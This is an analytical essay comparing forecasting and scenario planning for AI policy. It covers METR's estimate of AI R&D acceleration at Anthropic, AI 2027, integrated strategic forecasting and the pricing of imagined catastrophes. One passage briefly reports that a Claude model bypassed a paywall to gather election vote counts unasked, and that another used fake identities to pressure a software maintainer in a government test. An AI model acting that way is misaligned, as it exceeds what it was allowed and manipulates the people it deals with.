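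Montgomery and Nelson still see value in considering what is possible without asking how probable it is, because people tend to round small probabilities down to zero. American agencies didn't act on warnings about aircraft being used as weapons before September 2001 because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. The same year, an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack and showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, which was useful to know for any large epidemic, however unlikely a smallpox attack was.

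This is a good defence of exploring unlikely events, but not of discarding those that seem implausible. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold were badly wrong, yet someone with enough at stake could still have prepared for a 2.3% risk, whereas people are unlikely to prepare for a scenario that planners have discarded.

### Strong signals and hidden ones

Horizon scanners look for early, ambiguous signs of change, but much of the early evidence on AI was clear. The length of tasks that AI models could complete, as measured by METR, rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Developers were also multiplying the computing power of their largest training runs. These trends were visible on a chart, and a team of scanners writing weekly notes would have added little. Most forecasters knew of such figures and still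 expected slower progress than occurred.

Other signals are strong but hidden inside companies. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

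Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate.

A scanner who relied on Anthropic's public statements would have been slightly misled. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds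 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even people who accept the numbers disagree about what they mean. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same one-off benefit a year later, in which case there is less reason to expect further acceleration. In METR's own comparison, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, which gives this reading some support. But METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up around when reasoning models arrived on three of its four measures and none on the fourth.

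Foresight practitioners can therefore fairly reply that a precise number can still be a weak signal if its meaning is unclear. Precise numbers may also become scarcer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Qualitative scanning is more useful for misuse, institutions and politics, where there is often no data to plot. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal Anthropic project, although nobody had asked it to. In a British government test, another Claude model used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Neither incident is known to have caused serious harm, and neither is part of a trend that a forecaster could extend. Someone scanning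 for weak signals could still ask who would notice if an AI system used fake identities to pressure an election office.

Institutional signals can be equally hard to count. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. This may have been a scheduling problem or an early sign that companies will limit outside scrutiny as competition grows. A good scanning team would record it and watch for similar cases. Meaningful incidents are easy to pick out afterwards, but there is little evidence on how often scanners recognise them in time.

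### Choosing four scenarios out of 15 million

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, argues that the lack of base rates is a reason to use scenarios. Nobody can estimate the risk from the arrival of transformative AI from past cases, because there are none. The group adds that AI experts disagree widely and that forecasts on Metaculus have been worse for AI than for other subjects. Those on yes-or-no AI questions had a Brier score of 0.207, not far below the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

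The difficulty with scenarios is deciding which futures to include. Convergence describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 uncertainties, such as who leads in AI and how quickly it spreads. These had 47 possible values between them, which made 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues asked experts to forecast each uncertainty, then used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of their answers, with names such as "balancing act" and "accelerating change". Scenarios are meant to avoid relying on unreliable forecasts, but these were chosen using forecasts. As Convergence notes, they have predictive value only if the experts' forecasts do.

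CFG relied on its own judgement instead. It began with 25 uncertainties and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. Its staff discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because they thought governments would be unlikely to make AI such a high priority, which is a forecast without a stated probability. They also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, because misuse mattered more for policy rather than because such futures were unlikely. This is reasonable for planning, but it means readers can't infer the odds of a bad outcome from how many of the scenarios go badly.

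Planners can avoid some of this by studying one uncertainty at a time. When Hua and Belfield examined whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI developed, their five variables allowed 486 combinations, so they considered one variable at a time. But planners who do this could miss interactions between uncertainties. Convergence gives the example of someone who would normally prefer AI to arrive slowly, but might prefer it sooner if making it safe turned out to be easy.

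Missing base rates are therefore a problem for both methods. A planner has no more information than a forecaster about which of the 15 million futures deserve attention. Convergence concedes that most strategies will work in only some scenarios, and that planners must then decide which of those are more likely. Its argument is strongest for measures that help in nearly every scenario, because planners can choose these without estimating probabilities.

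### When the trend breaks

Forecasters often extrapolate when they lack a base rate, and on AI this has generally worked better than intuition. Extrapolation fails when the trend changes. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicts unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have predicted about a seventh of the decline that followed.

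Nobody is sure why this happened. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. On this view, the sudden drop is mostly delayed progress, and the new rate won't last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

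Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecaster who watched only loss would have thought AI had stopped improving, while task lengths grew from minutes to hours. Most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautions that pretraining loss doesn't capture the reinforcement learning that follows. The reverse may now be happening. Loss has broken from its earlier trend, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports no matching break in two broader indices of AI capability.

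A scenario team can prepare for a sudden acceleration in AI progress without predicting it, by including one scenario in which it happens, as the OECD does. The team could then work out in advance which safety checks would become too slow. But it can't say whether the acceleration will come next year or in ten years, which matters a great deal to a regulator with a fixed budget.

### Scenarios written to be checked

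Some scenarios are also forecasts. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research and builds superhuman AI. The story then divides into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They state that their goal is "predictive accuracy", a goal the Oxford school of scenario planning would reject, and they invite readers to judge them afterwards.

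So far, AI has advanced at least as fast as the scenario predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's estimate for Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The comparison is loose because METR measured how fast the models were improving from all causes, not just from AI doing research. The scenario has matched politics less well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that it had China centralising its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

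A story is an awkward way to present a forecast. Because of the title, many readers thought the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their median dates were somewhat later. As an invented example, suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the odds against it are four to one and the median is the end of 2029. A table of probabilities would make this obvious, but it is hard to show in a story because the writer has to choose one year.

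The authors have since revised their dates in both directions. In December 2025, their new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the dates earlier. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this revision, the author with the earliest dates had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They based the revision mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

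Forecasters are supposed to change their minds in response to evidence, and these authors did so openly. But such large swings within a year suggest that planners shouldn't base a policy on any one of their dates. The published scenario also stays the same as their views change, so a minister who reads only *AI 2027* won't learn of their doubts.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so there has been more time to test it. By Nardo's account, he correctly anticipated chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, the growth of AI agents, and the size of the largest training run in 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He expected a big surge in AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, including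 a Christian one. An important exception is US chip export controls, which *AI 2027* lists among his successes.

His record shows that a detailed scenario can be accurate five years ahead, but not that scenarios usually are. People remember this scenario because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the comparable stories from 2021 that failed. It also followed measured trends in computing power and model size, so its technical success is partly due to extrapolation. Nardo argues that the future of AI will increasingly depend on questions such as whether job losses cause a populist backlash, or whether the United States and China negotiate. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for those questions, and *AI 2027* treats the political response as something its model isn't meant to explain.

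## Can the two methods be combined, and does it help?

Scenario planners give decision-makers several futures without saying which to prepare for, while forecasters give exact odds on events too narrow to settle a policy. In 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining the methods by using scenarios to choose the questions that forecasters answer, and using the answers to judge which scenario is becoming more likely.

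Scoblic and Tetlock used the example of four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "triumphant" to "imploding". Nobody could score a forecast of a triumphant China, and they accept that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. So they broke the scenario into a cluster of mostly short-range questions, such as whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. One answer would reveal little, but if the forecasts for the whole cluster moved in the same direction, Washington would have reason to reconsider its strategy.

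American intelligence agencies have used a similar idea since the early 1960s, when they listed moves, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede a communist attack. Scoblic and Tetlock would define each such sign precisely and forecast whether it will appear. Precise definitions matter because people who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere. Forecasts also give earlier warning, since the probability of a sign can rise before the sign appears.

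Planners still have to choose the questions well. Growth above 10% in 2023 would have been surprising even if China were on its way to triumph, so a "no" to that question is almost no evidence about how China will fare in 2050.

### From a scenario to a scored question

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes an early working version of the idea, which the company Cultivate Labs developed from techniques used by American intelligence analysts. In 2026, RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus published a fuller version called integrated strategic forecasting. The regulator from the first section could follow its five steps.

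The regulator first decides on the topic, the timetable and who will use the results. Its team then writes scenarios as usual and breaks each one into drivers, sub-drivers and signals. A driver directly influences the outcome, and a signal is an event or measurement that shows which way a driver is moving. In the "fast, open" scenario, one driver is how far freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones. A sub-driver is how many chips the open developers can buy, and a signal would be an open model catching up within a year. The team turns each signal into a question with a deadline and resolution criteria. This produces more questions than anyone can forecast, so the team keeps those with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers it expects to improve a decision most.

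In the third step, the team draws a map linking each question to its signal and driver. As the forecasts change, the team uses them and the forecasters' reasons to update the scenarios. A surprising forecast prompts the team to re-examine the assumptions behind a scenario. Finally, the team briefs policymakers, ideally in time for their regular planning cycle, and starts again.

Getting from the forecasts back to the scenarios is the least exact step. The RAND Forecasting Initiative calls it "recomposition", and relies on managers, analysts and specialists to judge how the forecasts fit together. The result may be a dashboard, a report or an index. Scoring tests the forecasts of the signals but not the team's judgement of what the signals mean, so a team could have excellent Brier scores on every question and still expect the wrong scenario.

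### When is a signal worth waiting for?

An invented example shows what a good signal is worth. Suppose the regulator gives the fast, open scenario (A) a probability of 0.40. A precaution costs 1, prevents damage of 3 under A, and does nothing otherwise. Taking it immediately has an expected net benefit of 0.40 × 3 − 1 = 0.20. The precaution is worth taking whenever A is more than one-third likely.

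The regulator thinks an open model has a 0.8 chance of catching up under A and a 0.2 chance otherwise. The overall chance of this signal is therefore 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it appears, the probability of A rises to 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or 0.73. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.56, or 0.14, which is too low to justify the precaution. A regulator who waits and acts only if the signal appears takes the precaution 44% of the time and prevents the damage 32% of the time. The expected net benefit is 0.32 × 3 − 0.44 = 0.52, so the information is worth 0.32.

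Many signals are worth much less. Suppose a signal has a probability of 0.50 under A and 0.45 otherwise. The probability of A would be 0.43 if the signal appeared and 0.38 if it didn't. The regulator would take the precaution in both cases, so the signal is worth nothing, however well people forecast it.

Forecasts can be useful before a signal appears. The forecasters in the first section gave the open model a 70% chance of catching up, while the regulator's own figures implied 44%. If the regulator accepts their forecast of the signal, and their reasons have no other bearing on A, it should raise its probability for A to 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.14, or about 0.55. It should also find out why its own figures were so different.

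Waiting does well in this example partly because we assumed that delay doesn't make the precaution less effective. If delay meant that the precaution prevented damage of only 2, waiting would yield 0.32 × 2 − 0.44 = 0.20, the same as acting immediately. AI is changing fast enough that a regulator could easily lose that much by waiting. The result also depends heavily on the regulator's guesses of 0.8 and 0.2. If the true figures were 0.50 and 0.45, waiting for the signal would yield only 0.20 × 3 − 0.47 = 0.13, which is less than the regulator would get by ignoring the signal and acting immediately.

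Extra signals help only if they add information. Two independent signals as strong as the first would raise A to 0.91, but two questions that describe the same event in different words would leave it at 0.73. Questions about AI may overlap in this way, because one unexpected advance can settle a whole cluster of them.

### Putting a price on imagined disasters

The regulator could do this calculation only because somebody had thought of scenario A. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry more about AI disasters that nobody has thought of. Knightian uncertainty concerns events whose odds are unknown, but with advanced AI even the list of events is incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They aim to imagine more of the third group before they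 happen.

Carpenter and colleagues borrow their method from American terrorism insurance. A government exercise described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. In the AI version, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent from readily available compounds, makes it in a school or company laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride in.

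One group writes a story, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event in it is and how much damage it would do. The organisers add these estimates to those for disasters that have already happened, publish the story and the new total, and commission another story. They continue for as long as they expect another round to be worth its cost.

In the model, catastrophes arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. The expected annual loss is the average number of catastrophes a year multiplied by the average loss from each. A disaster that happens once in a thousand years on average and costs £10 billion therefore adds £10 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who considers only past disasters leaves out the full £10 million if this one has never happened before. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it unprompted underestimates the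 annual loss by £7.5 million on average.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is a good idea, because a writer who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to find it likely, and an underwriter who hasn't can disagree. But Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the underwriters may be as anxious as the writers. An inflated estimate could then persuade a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset it.

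The bigger problem is that underwriters don't have base rates either. They can estimate how often a familiar disaster happens by dividing past cases by years observed, but an imagined disaster has no past cases. The terrorism exercise doesn't help much, because it asked insurers how much they would lose, not how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues concede that there is "no reality check" on the loss estimates. Their model assumes that the errors average zero, so they make the total less precise but don't push it up or down. That assumption is optimistic, because most forecasters erred in the same direction on AI progress, and if underwriters also share a bias, pricing more scenarios won't remove it.

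The total could also be misleading if stories overlap, because it would include some losses twice. A long list of priced disasters might also make officials forget the ones missing from it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this danger of overconfidence, but say the best way to find out whether the method is useless is to try it.

The scenarios may be useful even if the prices are wrong. Working through the subway attack led to a possible safeguard, in which a suspicious request to an AI model would prompt security agencies to check laboratories for the necessary materials. A government could adopt this safeguard without agreeing on how likely an attack is.

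### RAND's advice on planning for AGI

Sarma and colleagues, in RAND's report on AGI forecasting, suggest that planners treat the forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and agencies could prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way. Some measures, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, make sense whenever AGI arrives, while others, such as aggressive safety requirements in the near term, make sense only if it arrives soon.

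They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if nobody has released the model. Labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs, although governments need years to set up retraining and benefit systems. Support for research should continue regardless of AI timelines.

For the policies that do depend on timing, Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically in response. They take this as evidence that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that people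 dispute their importance when AI reaches them.

The two pieces of advice are consistent if a trigger commits officials to a review but not to a particular response. But a review is easy to postpone, and the same history also supports a different conclusion, that policy may have stayed the same because nobody had committed to changing it. The trigger for research automation has a further problem because AI companies hold most of the relevant data.

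Sarma and colleagues consider the argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. They reply that excessive caution has real downsides that are hard to see, such as rules that favour large companies or research that nobody carries out. Taken far enough, the argument would justify almost any precaution. This objection is fair, but it also means that planners cannot avoid probabilities entirely, because they have no good way to judge how much preparation is too much without estimating how likely a scenario is.

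### Can near-term questions settle long-term disputes?

A cluster of short-range questions is useful only if the answers are informative about the long run. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides the best evidence on this. It reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise with 22 AI sceptics and worried specialists.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours over the eight weeks and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk barely changed, while the concerned group's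 fell by five percentage points. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they heard.

Even the best questions were expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects were not a strong question for either group, so a government could run an accurate forecasting tournament on AI and the economy and learn very little about the risk of catastrophe.

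Much of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

This was a hard test for near-term questions because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. The institute points out that if one question could settle the matter, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Planners might benefit more, because signals are most useful to people who are undecided, as planners choosing between scenarios often are. In the worked example, the strong signal was four times as likely under scenario A as otherwise, and it raised the regulator's probability for that scenario from 40% to 73%. The same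 evidence would raise a sceptic's probability from 0.1% to only 0.4%.

Interviewing experts may also produce better forecasting questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used expert interviews to build networks of questions in which each answer changes the odds of later events. Of the 75 resulting questions, those resolving in 2030 were rated nine times as informative as questions taken from forecasting platforms. This suggests that planners shouldn't just borrow existing questions from platforms. But the ratings came from asking eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether changes of that size would be justified.

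### Will policymakers use the results?

Policymakers have mostly ignored forecasts so far. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found the policy process "essentially ignored" forecasts from the American intelligence tournament and a similar project. The author knew of no part of the foreign policy process that used forecasting methods, and thought there was too little research or experience to know whether the process could use them.

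Sarma and colleagues put some of the blame on the questions. A minister who hears that an event is 20% likely still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it less likely. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if a government adopts a given policy. Scoblic and Tetlock put more of the blame on organisations, where daily business leaves too little time to think about the future. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) suggests adding forecasting to the scenario planning and other techniques that intelligence analysts already use. That seems more realistic than asking agencies to adopt a new system.

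In May 2025, RAND (2025) said that its Forecasting Initiative, which carried out the work on integrated strategic forecasting, aimed to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions. RAND has since closed the initiative. The closure removes one of the few organisations with years of practice at turning strategic issues into forecasting questions, but it doesn't show that the method failed, since research groups close for many reasons.

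### Would AI forecasters make it cheap?

AI could greatly reduce the work of combining the two methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's exercise on one topic took its 22 participants roughly a thousand hours. AI forecasters now score almost as well as superforecasters on the ForecastBench index, and Metaculus runs a tournament that compares AI systems with its human forecasters. Metaculus has also used AI to map forecasting questions about the effects of AI agents on desktop computers. A ministry could have an AI system suggest hundreds of signals for each scenario and update every forecast daily, so its scenarios would be less likely to go out of date before anyone used them.

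Adding more AI forecasts helps only up to a point, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging their forecasts therefore removes less error than averaging those of people who think differently. The AI systems' scores also come from questions that resolve soon enough to check, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems can judge what a signal in 2027 implies for 2050.

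Conditional forecasts are especially hard to check. If a forecaster gives the probability of an accident under a licensing law, and no government passes the law, nobody can score the forecast. If each condition has a 1% chance of being met, about one in a hundred such forecasts can be scored. Karger and colleagues describe a related difficulty with existential risk, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

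Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about the effect of a policy. Suppose alarming and calm years are equally common, and licensing cuts the risk of an accident by a quarter in both, from 40% to 30% in alarming years and from 8% to 6% in calm ones. Governments introduce licensing in 90% of alarming years but only 10% of calm years. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give a 28% chance of an accident with licensing and 11% without it. A minister who compared the two figures would conclude that licensing raises the risk of an accident. To estimate its effect, the forecaster would have to compare equally alarming years with and without licensing, but governments rarely go without licensing in alarming years or introduce it in calm ones.
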